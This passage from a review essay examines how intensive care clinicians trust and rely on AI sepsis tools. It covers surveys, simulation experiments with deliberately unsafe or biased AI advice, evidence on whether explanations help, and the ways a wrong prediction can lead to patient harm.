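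These two demands are hard to meet together, because a prediction that agrees with the clinician offers only reassurance and one that disagrees looks wrong. Predictions have the most influence when the clinician is undecided. The three clinicians in the "consider" group deferred to the AI Clinician only when unsure, and a negotiator who thought the choice between fluid and vasopressor was "a coin toss" followed its recommendation. Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, reviewed 50 studies of staff views from many settings and likewise found that staff valued predictions when the data were unclear. But a clinician who is unsure what to do is also less able to recognise a bad recommendation.

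### Fit with the bedside picture

ICU staff can compare a prediction with the patient in front of them, and they generally put more trust in what they see. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the AI Clinician study said they would want more information from the bedside. They mentioned, for example, raising the patient's legs, which sends blood back to the heart and helps show whether more fluid would work.

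*Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports on two group interviews with three resident doctors and four nurses from an ICU in Bristol, England. Participants stressed the importance of what they called end-of-bed information, such as how ill a patient looks or whether a confused patient needs constant attention. The patient's record captures this information poorly. One doctor said the team would note a suggestion that did not fit the patient and "respectfully ignore it". The doctor did not expect this to damage trust, because the team already does it all the time.

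Staff are more cautious about a prediction when they doubt the data behind it. A nurse on the cardiothoracic unit pointed out that a monitor can register the movement of someone brushing their teeth as a dangerous heart rhythm. Others said that nurses fall behind with charting when the unit is busy, so a model may work from old measurements when a patient's condition is changing fastest.

Clinicians can also lose trust in a model when its advice departs from normal practice. Eight clinicians in the AI Clinician study expected the program to follow the sepsis guidelines and recommend fluid before a vasopressor. One attending began to lose faith in the program when it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was not low. Another had never ordered as little as 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours. The program's fluid dose ranges were low, probably because patients in the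 past records had received little fluid in most four-hour blocks.

Trust also seems to fall as patients get sicker. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, 39 of them from ICUs and 13 from emergency departments. They asked whether respondents would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient:

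| Patient | Share who would trust the AI |
|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 47% |
| In the emergency department, without a diagnosis | 44% |
| Critically ill, in an ICU | 44% |

The decline from the stable patient to each of the other three was statistically significant, but those three did not differ significantly from one another. Similarly, among clinicians using the AI Clinician, negotiators were more willing to accept advice they disagreed with when the patient seemed fairly stable.

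By contrast, when presented with a case of septic shock, five of the clinicians Darla and colleagues interviewed were sceptical of AI for the first fluids and for choosing antibiotics in a simple case, but more open to it for later fluids, the choice of vasopressor and steroids. The two results may be compatible, though five people are too few to be sure. Severe illness makes a mistake more harmful, whereas a complicated decision leaves the clinician less sure of the answer and more willing to take advice.

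### A clear next action

Staff want to know what to do in response to an alert. An experienced nurse on the cardiothoracic unit asked whether it meant drawing blood for tests or giving more blood pressure medicine. In Draeger's review, nurses preferred alerts that led into an established treatment protocol.

The strongest approval came from an emergency department, where the required action was unusually clear. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* describes a system that paged the attending doctor when a patient with possible sepsis had not received a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics. In 61 of 70 survey responses, doctors rated the pages helpful or better. The system also interrupted doctors rarely, sending 371 pages in 35 days, or less than one per attending shift. However, there were few responses relative to the number of pages,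 and doctors who disliked the pages may have been less likely to reply. The team later removed reminders to start vasopressors because bedside monitors already warned staff about low blood pressure.

Staff find it easier to accept a computer pointing out a missing blood test than making a treatment decision. One of the Bristol doctors was uncomfortable with a system recommending any action and preferred to see the data and decide. This doctor also worried that a list of three options would stop people from thinking of a fourth. Others in the group thought staff would accept the same advice more readily if the system presented it as options rather than as an instruction.

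The interviews at Emory also suggest that clinicians prefer to have control. Darla's team showed 11 clinicians mock alerts that proposed changing a patient's intravenous fluid from saline to another type. Ten preferred a version that asked them to opt in to the change over one that asked them to opt out. The two versions also differed in wording, which may partly explain the preference.

### Who endorsed the tool, and who answers for an error

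Clinicians who have not yet used a model have to rely on other people's judgement of it. Nine of the 14 people Rahman interviewed mentioned evidence and clinical usefulness as a basis for trust, and two mentioned the support of respected colleagues. In the AI Clinician study, one attending said that a trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* showing better outcomes would make the program seem "kind of useful". Another would be convinced if the program matched their own past decisions 95% of the time. A program that agreed with the doctor that often might save the doctor work but would rarely improve on the doctor's decisions.

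Many clinicians also want evidence from their own hospital. A senior cardiologist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a study of several specialties, wanted proof that AI was safe in local patients before trusting it fully.

Clinicians' caution makes it hard to produce the evidence they ask for. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that clinicians will not follow a recommender until a convincing trial supports it, but a trial can only show whether the advice works if clinicians follow it. Trials are harder still when clinicians accept only part of a recommendation, because patients in the AI group may then receive neither the usual treatment nor the recommended one.

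The label "AI" may put some staff off. Eight of the 11 clinicians at Emory preferred a mock alert that did not mention AI, and an ICU doctor among them said people were tired of the term. The alerts also differed in other ways, so the label may not explain the preference.

Much less is known about how fear of blame affects decisions. In Draeger's review, nurses and acute care doctors saw the final responsibility as theirs. Several of the Emory clinicians insisted on being able to override the software, which makes sense if they expect to answer for the result. A junior doctor in Rahman's study expected predictions to become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white over someone's gut feeling. If so, a doctor might follow a doubtful alert because ignoring it would be harder to defend, though interviews cannot show how often that happens.

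### Nurses and doctors

The same alert can be more useful to a nurse than to a doctor. A nurse who suspects sepsis usually needs a doctor's order to start treatment, and nurses in Draeger's review said this dependence causes delays. An alert gives the nurse another reason to call the doctor, who by then may need help choosing a treatment more than another warning. Staff preferences at Emory fit this division of work. Nurses most wanted help interpreting images and predicting deterioration and sepsis, while intensivists, the doctors who specialise in intensive care, preferred help with antibiotics and images.

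The Bristol interviews suggest a similar difference. One nurse would have welcomed an alert as a prompt to think of something they had missed. The doctor who disliked recommendations would also have taken an alert as a reason to look again, but would not have acted on the alert alone.

Nurses and doctors may also see different samples of a model's output. On the cardiothoracic unit, nurses often checked the data before telling a doctor or advanced practice provider about a problem, which spared their colleagues many false alarms. If they did the same with the model's alerts, nurses would see most of the false ones, while doctors would mainly see those that nurses had checked and passed on. Doctors could then form a better opinion of the model than nurses, even though both groups had judged it fairly from what they saw.

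These differences are based on small numbers. Darla and colleagues surveyed only 12 nurses and eight intensivists, and some of the nurses may have worked outside intensive care. The AI Clinician study included no bedside nurses, so it cannot be used to compare the two groups.

### Juniors and seniors

Many clinicians expect predictive models to help junior staff most. Draeger's review found this view in earlier studies, and several of Rahman's participants held it too. A doctor on the cardiothoracic unit thought people with long experience would not trust a model, but those who started their careers with one would get used to it.

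Most of these statements are guesses about other people. For example, an experienced nurse on that unit did not expect to benefit from the proposed system but thought newer staff would. One newer nurse did expect to benefit but had not yet used it.

The clinicians who used the AI Clinician did not divide clearly by seniority. Both members of the "trust" group were attendings, but so were five of the seven who ignored the program. Because 15 of the 24 participants were attendings, two people chosen at random would both have been attendings 38% of the time. The study is too small to rule out an effect of seniority, but it does not support the idea that senior doctors are the ones who refuse advice.

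### What staff say about explanations

Nearly all staff say they want to know why a model made its prediction. All 57 respondents at Emory rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increased their trust.

Rahman's interviews suggest that the wish for explanations has limits. Participants thought explanations mattered most for unfamiliar tools, complex patients and less experienced staff, and expected to need them less for simple matters such as allocating a bed. Seven of the 14 participants wanted explanations to be short and optional. Six valued accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, because they would examine a patient after a reliable alert even if the stated reason was poor.

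Participants also saw two real cases in which two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same prediction. In one case, only the first method put the vital sign that later triggered an alarm at the top of its list. In the other, both methods identified the right vital sign but ranked it differently. Most participants did not mind the discrepancies as long as the prediction was right. Every prediction they saw was correct, so the study did not test how they would respond to a persuasive explanation of a wrong one.

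Rahman concludes that explanations help establish trust at first and matter less as staff become familiar with a tool. This is plausible, but it is based on one interview with each participant, lasting up to an hour, about a prototype. Nobody followed the participants as they gained experience with it.

An explanation can also reduce trust. One attending rejected the AI Clinician's advice after seeing no reason why a low level of urea, a waste product in the blood, should favour fluid over a vasopressor. The explanatory chart showed only why the program had placed the patient in one of its 750 groups, not why it recommended a particular treatment for that group.

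### Why stated trust is weak evidence of reliance

Clinicians' use of a model often doesn't match what they say about it. Staff on the cardiothoracic unit were cautiously optimistic about AI in general and keen to help design a new tool, but they rarely used the sepsis model they already had.

In the AI Clinician study, all the clinicians saw plain text first and then, in the same session, a chart showing which measurements had influenced the program. With the chart, they rated the program 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher, but their agreement with its recommendations stayed at about 42%. The chart may not have caused the higher ratings, because the clinicians had more practice by the time they saw it.

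Most survey answers concern software the respondents have never used. Only 22 of the 57 clinicians at Emory had used AI in clinical practice, including 12 of the 39 from ICUs. Darla and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how acceptable the tools seemed, not how staff used them. They recruited partly through mailing lists and flyers and could not calculate a response rate, so people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer. Several team members were also working on a trial of the alert that the mock-ups imitated.

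Clinicians are not always aware of what influences them. Almost every clinician in these studies said that human judgement should come first, including some who went on to change a treatment after seeing the AI's advice. A clinician can sincerely believe this and still follow a wrong recommendation when tired.

Nobody knows which treatment was best for those four patients, so even a perfect record of how clinicians responded to the AI Clinician would not show whether they relied on it appropriately. Researchers can measure over-reliance only when they know the advice is wrong, which is why some have given ICU doctors deliberately unsafe recommendations.

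## What intensive care doctors do when the AI is wrong, and whether explanations help

In a simulation suite at Imperial College London, Festor and colleagues showed 38 ICU doctors drug doses that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and knew that a third were unsafe. The doctors would have stopped most of the unsafe ones. Researchers outside intensive care have tested less obvious errors, which misled many clinicians, in one experiment even when an on-screen explanation should have revealed the mistake.

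### Six simulated patients with sepsis

Each doctor made a ward round of six patients. The room held a mannequin to examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, and a researcher played the bedside nurse. After assessing a patient, the doctor chose doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, rated their confidence and said whether they would want help from a senior colleague. A large screen then showed the AI's doses with four kinds of explanation. The doctor chose doses again and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically.

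The researchers told the doctors that the system had done well on past records but nobody had tested it on new patients. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme over- or underdoses of fluid, noradrenaline or both. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure. The recommendation for the first patient was always safe, to establish some trust.

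Labelling a dose as safe or unsafe takes judgement, because nobody knows the best dose for a given patient with sepsis. Doctors in a pilot agreed with 93% of the labels, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same experiment.

### How often doctors stopped the advice

The 38 doctors completed 228 trials, 152 with safe advice and 76 with unsafe advice. They would have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations and 83% of the unsafe ones, which leaves about 13 trials in which a doctor would have let a dangerous dose go ahead.

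The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 92%, because it adds the trials in which doctors did not stop the unsafe advice but asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that a senior doctor would most likely have rejected it. The abstract compares this 92% with 29% for safe advice, but the 29% excludes requests for help, so the like-for-like comparison is 83% with 29%. Doctors asked for help in 36% of the trials with safe advice, so including those requests would put the safe figure between 36% and 65%.

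Doctors wanted help in 40% of trials before they saw any advice, and in 57% after they saw unsafe advice. Juniors, who had less than five years in intensive care, asked for help much more often than seniors (70% against 28%). Juniors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations themselves and seniors stopped 83%, but the difference was not statistically significant. When requests for help are also counted as catching the error, juniors caught 94% and seniors 91%. That protection depends on a senior colleague being free to answer, which is less certain at night.

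In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, accepted an unsafe recommendation they had first stopped. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and a real colleague might be more persuasive than a nurse following a script.

The safe recommendations that doctors stopped are harder to interpret. Before seeing the AI, the doctors chose widely differing doses for the same patient, so one doctor could reasonably refuse what another considered normal. But if a future recommender chose better doses than doctors do, patients would lose that benefit each time a doctor refused.

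On a real unit, safe advice would also make up a larger share of the recommendations doctors refuse. In the simulation, about 63 of the 107 recommendations that doctors stopped were unsafe, or 59%. If one recommendation in 20 were unsafe and doctors behaved in the same way, only 13% of those they stopped would be unsafe. In the same way, most sepsis alerts are false because sepsis is rare.

### How far the doses moved

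A doctor who would stop the machine may still move towards its dose. Festor and colleagues measured this with a formula:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

As on the reliance scale in the pathology experiment, 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

Suppose the doctor treating the man on noradrenaline first chooses 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The AI advises 0.15 and the doctor settles on 0.11, so the influence is 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2. Now suppose the AI advises a dangerous 0.50 instead and the doctor settles on 0.18. The influence is 0.08 / 0.40, which is again 0.2. The doctor has given both recommendations the same weight, but the second change is eight times as large, and the man receives nearly twice the doctor's first choice of dose.

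These doses are invented, but the size of the changes matches the experiment. Doctors changed noradrenaline doses by an average of 0.01 after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice, and the influence score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. They changed fluid doses by 80 millilitres an hour after safe advice and 40 after unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues write that unsafe advice had less influence, which fits the results for fluid but not for noradrenaline.

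Doctors changed at least one dose in 46% of all trials. Those who moved their doses furthest towards unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, so a colleague might have corrected some of the changes. The question about stopping the machine does not measure these dose changes. They may matter more for patients than the 83% figure, because a recommender such as the AI Clinician advises a doctor and does not run the pump.

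### Why a real unit might catch fewer errors

The experiment probably made unsafe advice easier to reject than it would be in practice, because the unsafe doses were extreme. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the results could therefore overstate how often doctors would stop bad advice. An ICU doctor can reject a huge dose of noradrenaline at a glance, but might accept one that is a third too high.

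The high frequency of unsafe advice probably raised the figure too. People tend to miss errors more often when errors are rare, and a doctor who has just seen one dangerous dose has good reason to examine the next recommendation closely. No hospital would keep a recommender that was dangerous a third of the time, so doctors in practice would see fewer dangerous recommendations and be less watchful.

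The doctors chose their own dose before they saw the AI's. This order probably raised the figure as well, because in puzzle experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, people copied less of the AI's wrong advice when they had answered first, particularly under time pressure. A recommender that displays its dose as soon as a doctor opens the chart would remove that safeguard.

The doctors also faced no time pressure. The 19 whose eye movements the team recorded took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient, with no other patients or phone calls to interrupt them. Doctors in a hurry would probably catch a smaller share of the errors. Asking doctors directly about stopping the machine may also have helped, because it prompted them to consider whether the advice was dangerous.

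Other features work in the opposite direction. A mannequin cannot show mottled skin, and the doctors could not use advanced heart monitoring or change other parts of the treatment. ICU doctors also rarely prescribe an exact hourly dose, because the nurse usually adjusts the drug to reach a target blood pressure. A nurse who saw the pressure climbing well above the target would turn the pump down, even if the doctor had accepted a higher dose from the AI.

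The 95% confidence interval for the 83% figure runs from 75% to 91%. The interval should probably be somewhat wider, because the calculation treats all 76 trials as independent although each doctor contributed two. The figure is a reasonable estimate of what unhurried doctors can do when the doses are extreme, but it would be a poor forecast for moderate errors on a busy shift.

### Where the doctors looked

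All 38 doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, and 19 of them produced data good enough to analyse. Nagendran and colleagues counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, a significant difference. Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommended doses.

The four explanations appeared at the same time, one in each corner of the screen. They gave the AI's estimate of how much better its dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five measurements that had counted most, and the three past cases that had most influenced the AI. The explanations drew 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe, a quarter more than the 75 when it was safe. The difference was not significant, but the team calculated afterwards that 19 doctors were too few to detect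 one reliably, so doctors may still have consulted the explanations more when the advice looked wrong.

The case for explanations is that a doctor who sees a strange dose can read the reasons for it, find them poor and reject the dose. This can work only if the reasons look worse when the advice is bad. In this experiment they did not, because each patient came with the same four explanations whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Every recommendation came with explanations, so there is no way to tell whether they raised or lowered the 83%.

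The doctors did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice either. They had already examined all three, and could probably tell that an extreme dose was wrong without checking again. More of them might have gone back to the chart if the errors had been subtler.

On average, the doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they looked at it. The interviews and surveys of ICU staff, in which nearly everyone asks for explanations, are therefore weak evidence of how staff would use them.

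### The same dosing advice with and without an explanation

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an earlier experiment from the same group, included the comparison that the simulation lacked. In it, 86 ICU doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients described on a computer screen. They had no help for some patients. For others, they saw the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the measurements that had most influenced those doses.

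AI advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no further measurable effect. Fluid doses differed from those of unaided doctors by an average of 90 millilitres an hour with plain AI advice and 85 with an explanation. Vasopressor doses differed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases.

The AI accounted for only part of the 90-millilitre gap. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so some of the gap is ordinary disagreement between them. When doctors saw their peers' doses, the gap was 70 millilitres and was not statistically significant.

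Several doctors said the listed measurements made no physiological sense to them. This is a problem for any recommender meant to find patterns doctors have missed, because an accurate explanation of such a pattern may look implausible. Doctors' enthusiasm for AI and years of experience had little or no relation to how closely they followed the advice.

The researchers did not plant errors in this experiment, and nobody knew the right doses. They could therefore measure how far AI advice changed a prescription, but could not tell whether the change was a mistake. To test whether an explanation can stop clinicians from following bad advice, researchers need to use advice they know is wrong and an explanation that reveals the error.

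### Biased models and revealing heatmaps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) met both conditions in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants worked in general hospital medicine, not intensive care, but the patients in the online cases had acute respiratory failure, which often leads to intensive care.

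For each patient, participants read the history, examination and laboratory results and looked at a chest X-ray. They then judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways) was a cause. They did the first two cases without AI. In the next six they saw an AI's predictions, which came from a reasonably accurate model in three cases and from a model the team had deliberately biased in the other three. About half the participants also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most affected the prediction.

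The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, whether or not they had it. Its heatmap highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought such explanations were obvious and had expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

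Participants made 73.0% of the judgements correctly without AI. The table shows how the predictions changed that figure, in percentage points:

| Model | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Each patient required three judgements, so a loss of 11.3 points means about one extra wrong judgement for every three patients. Most of the loss came from diagnosing diseases the patients did not have.

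The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could have made the loss slightly worse or reversed more than half of it, but they are unlikely to have reversed all of it.

Other kinds of explanation might work better than heatmaps. A clinician looking at a heatmap has to know what the colours mean and then realise that a collarbone has no bearing on pneumonia. A plain statement that the prediction depended mainly on the patient's age would require less of the reader, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test that kind of explanation.

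### Planted errors in a language model's advice

Doctors now also consult language models, which produce advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

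One group received recommendations without errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registration on MedPath describes these errors as "subtle yet clinically significant". The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

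The average includes three cases without errors. If the doctors did equally well on those, the loss in the faulty cases was about 28 points.

Some of that loss may come from lacking correct advice rather than from being misled by wrong advice. The comparison group had correct advice for every case, and no group worked without advice, so a doctor who ignored a faulty recommendation could still have scored lower than one who was shown the right answer. Jabbour's trial gives clearer evidence of harm because it compared clinicians' accuracy under bad advice with their accuracy when they worked alone.

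The trial also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Doctors were still vulnerable to the chatbot's mistakes after 20 hours of training, even though they were free to ignore its advice.

### Obvious errors and plausible ones

Radiologists, too, have followed wrong advice at high rates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

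| Experiment | Participants | Wrong advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | 38 ICU doctors | Extreme drug doses | Doctors would have stopped 83% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Biased diagnoses | Accuracy 11.3 points lower than without AI |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* | 44 doctors | Subtle errors in half the written cases | Score 14.0 points lower than with correct advice |
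| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Wrong mammogram ratings | 20% to 46% rated correctly, depending on experience |

The results are measured on different scales, but together they suggest that clinicians catch gross errors and often miss plausible ones. ICU doctors know the normal range of noradrenaline doses and can check a recommendation against it in seconds. But a doctor looking at a hazy X-ray may already be unsure whether it shows pneumonia or heart failure. If the AI suggests the wrong one, that may be enough to persuade the doctor.

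In the Imperial simulation, 33% of the advice was unsafe, and in the later part of the mammogram experiment, 30% was wrong. These rates are too similar to explain the contrast between the ICU doctors and the radiologists. But the radiologists first received ten correct suggestions, while the ICU doctors were guaranteed only one. That longer run of good advice may have made the radiologists less careful.

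The experiments also differ in specialty, task and participants' seniority, and none varied the size of the error while keeping the rest the same. A direct test would give ICU doctors doses that were 20%, 50% and 200% too high and record how often they stopped each. It would be hard to establish that the 20% dose was wrong, since experts disagree by more than that. Researchers can get around this by simulating outcomes. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with critical care physicians that did this, so that some treatments counted as the best ones. The experiment also recorded separately whether physicians chose a treatment that the AI had mentioned or one close to it.

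A false sepsis alert is much more like a biased diagnosis than an extreme dose. The patient usually has a fast heart rate or a raised white cell count and could well have sepsis. A score of 38 does not look impossible the way a tenfold dose does. The 83% from the simulation is therefore weak evidence of how often ICU staff would recognise a wrong prediction.

### Whether explanations help clinicians tell right from wrong

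Explanations can improve average performance without helping people spot the AI's errors. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), when the AI was right, explanations raised the share of participants' answers that followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

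If p is the share of advice that is right, the change in accuracy is

4.7 × p − 2.3 × (1 − p)

percentage points, taking both estimates at face value. This is positive whenever more than about a third of the advice is right. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, explanations would raise accuracy by about 3.3 points, although participants were no better at telling good advice from bad. They simply accepted more of it. A hospital that tested only average accuracy would conclude that the explanations worked.

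Studies with clinicians mostly fit this pattern. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* describes an experiment in which clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Some of the AI's recommendations were for the drug that five experts had rated lowest. According to the Imperial group, explanations did not stop clinicians from following these recommendations. The Imperial papers also cite an experiment with people outside medicine in which both good and poor explanations increased the AI's influence. Participants may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality.

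Explanations can also fail to help when the AI is useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a map of the important areas. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

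A language model can write out its reasoning in sentences, which might be easier to check than a heatmap. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received a biased answer often failed to improve their diagnosis or made it worse, and seeing the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect. That result is weak because the confidence interval for the odds ratio associated with a biased answer ran from 6 to nearly 5,900.

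Experience may help clinicians resist wrong AI advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes work by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnoses, in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. The same paper concludes that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong.

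Warning doctors that a particular answer may be wrong might be more useful than giving them a reason for the answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, another preprint, reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it faulty. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light that summarized ratings from three language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the two cues separately or compare them with an explanation.

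There is little evidence from intensive care. The Imperial dosing experiment and the AI Clinician study by Sivaraman and colleagues both compared advice with and without explanations, but neither included deliberately wrong advice. These studies do not show that explanations cannot help ICU staff, but a hospital has no good reason to rely on explanations as its protection against bad advice.

### What one session cannot show

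The doctors in the simulation spent about an hour with the AI, whereas staff on a real unit would use it for months. Wang and Baiocchi divide the effect of an algorithm into parts that a single session cannot separate. The immediate effect is the difference it makes the first time someone uses it. The habituation effect is the further change that comes with repeated use:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

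Suppose doctors choose an acceptable dose for 80% of patients without a recommender and for 86% on the first day with one. After six months, they check its advice less and the figure falls to 78%. The immediate effect is +6 percentage points, the habituation effect is −8, and the overall effect is −2. A one-session experiment would measure only the immediate gain, so its results would support using the system.

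Wang and Baiocchi add a skilling effect, which is the change in unaided performance after someone has used the algorithm and then lost access to it. If the same doctors managed 80% before using the algorithm but only 75% during a computer failure, the skilling effect would be −5 points. These numbers are invented, and the changes could also go the other way. Doctors might learn which kinds of patient the recommender handles badly and start to reject its wrong recommendations.

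Short experiments also mix these effects together. In many trials each participant makes some decisions with the algorithm and others without it, as the 86 doctors in the Imperial dosing experiment did. What a doctor learns from the AI on one case can then affect the next decision, even if it is made without AI. An unsafe recommendation for the second patient in the simulation could have made a doctor more suspicious for the other four. Wang and Baiocchi show that randomizing each decision separately gives biased estimates when automation bias or alert fatigue grows, or when users gradually learn how far to trust the algorithm.

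In one proposed trial, some staff always have the algorithm, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. Comparing people who have just started using it with people who have used it for months estimates the habituation effect, and comparing people who have just lost it with people who never had it estimates the skilling effect. These estimates are less precise than those from simpler designs, so the trial needs more staff.

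Researchers could invite the same doctors back to a simulation suite after one, three and six months of using a recommender, and include one unsafe dose among many safe ones in each session. The test would have to be simulated because researchers could not plant dangerous doses on a working unit. If the doctors stopped a smaller share of the unsafe doses in later sessions, that would be direct evidence that familiarity had weakened their checking.

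## How a misleading prediction leads to harm

A wrong prediction harms a patient only if someone gives, delays or stops treatment because of it, or neglects another patient to deal with it. Researchers have usually studied each step from prediction to harm separately, so even good evidence that a model makes errors doesn't establish that those errors hurt anyone.

The table grades each step by the strongest evidence described here. "Observed" means researchers found it in real hospital records or practice. "Simulated" means they found it in an experiment with imagined patients or in a computer model, and "argued" means it is supported only by reasoning. An injury counts as observed only if someone traced it to a model's error.

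| Route | Model error | Staff decision | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false alert leads to needless treatment | Observed | Simulated | Argued |
| A low score delays treatment | Observed | Argued | Argued |
| A false alert takes attention from another patient | Observed | Argued | Argued |
| A predicted death leads staff to withdraw treatment | Observed | Argued | Simulated |
| A model mistakes a doctor's suspicion for a sign of disease | Observed | Argued | Argued |
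| A recommender learns unsuitable doses | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated, as a lost benefit |
| Retraining makes a model worse | Simulated | Argued | Argued |

### Treatment after a false alert

False sepsis alerts are common in intensive care. The BIAlert model, for example, flagged a third of the critical care patients who did not have sepsis. Much less is known about how often staff treat these patients for sepsis because of the alert. The closest evidence is an experiment by Jabbour's team, in which biased predictions led hospital clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients in online cases did not have.

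The treatments themselves can do harm. Some antibiotics damage the kidneys, extra fluid can collect in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can leave the gut or fingers without enough blood. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) note in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* that doctors frequently give too much early sepsis treatment. This happens without any model, so an alert that comes before a needless treatment may not have caused it.

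By a rough estimate, such injuries could be rare. If 5.6% of ICU patients develop sepsis, BIAlert's specificity implies about 31 false alerts per 100 patients. Suppose one in five of these alerts leads staff to start antibiotics they would not otherwise have given, and one in 20 of the patients treated has a serious side effect. Both of these rates are invented. The result would be about 0.3 injuries per 100 patients, or about two a year on a unit with 600 annual admissions.

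Treatment can also hide the error. If the patient recovers after antibiotics, staff may believe they caught sepsis early.

### A low score and a late start

A model that misses sepsis could delay treatment if staff assume that a patient without an alert doesn't have it. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a test of the model in eight New York emergency departments. The model missed 64% of the 189 sepsis cases among 166,943 visits. Staff could still find the absence of an alert reassuring, because sepsis was so rare that 99% of children without an alert did not have it.

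That 99% mostly reflects how rare sepsis was. A child's overall risk was about 0.11%, and by the reported figures it was still about 0.07% when the model gave no alert, only about a third lower. The researchers warned that such a model might give "a false sense of security", but they did not observe whether it affected staff behaviour. The laboratory experiment by Dixon's team suggests the opposite effect for a model with many false alerts, since false alarms made people less willing to relax when no alarm sounded.

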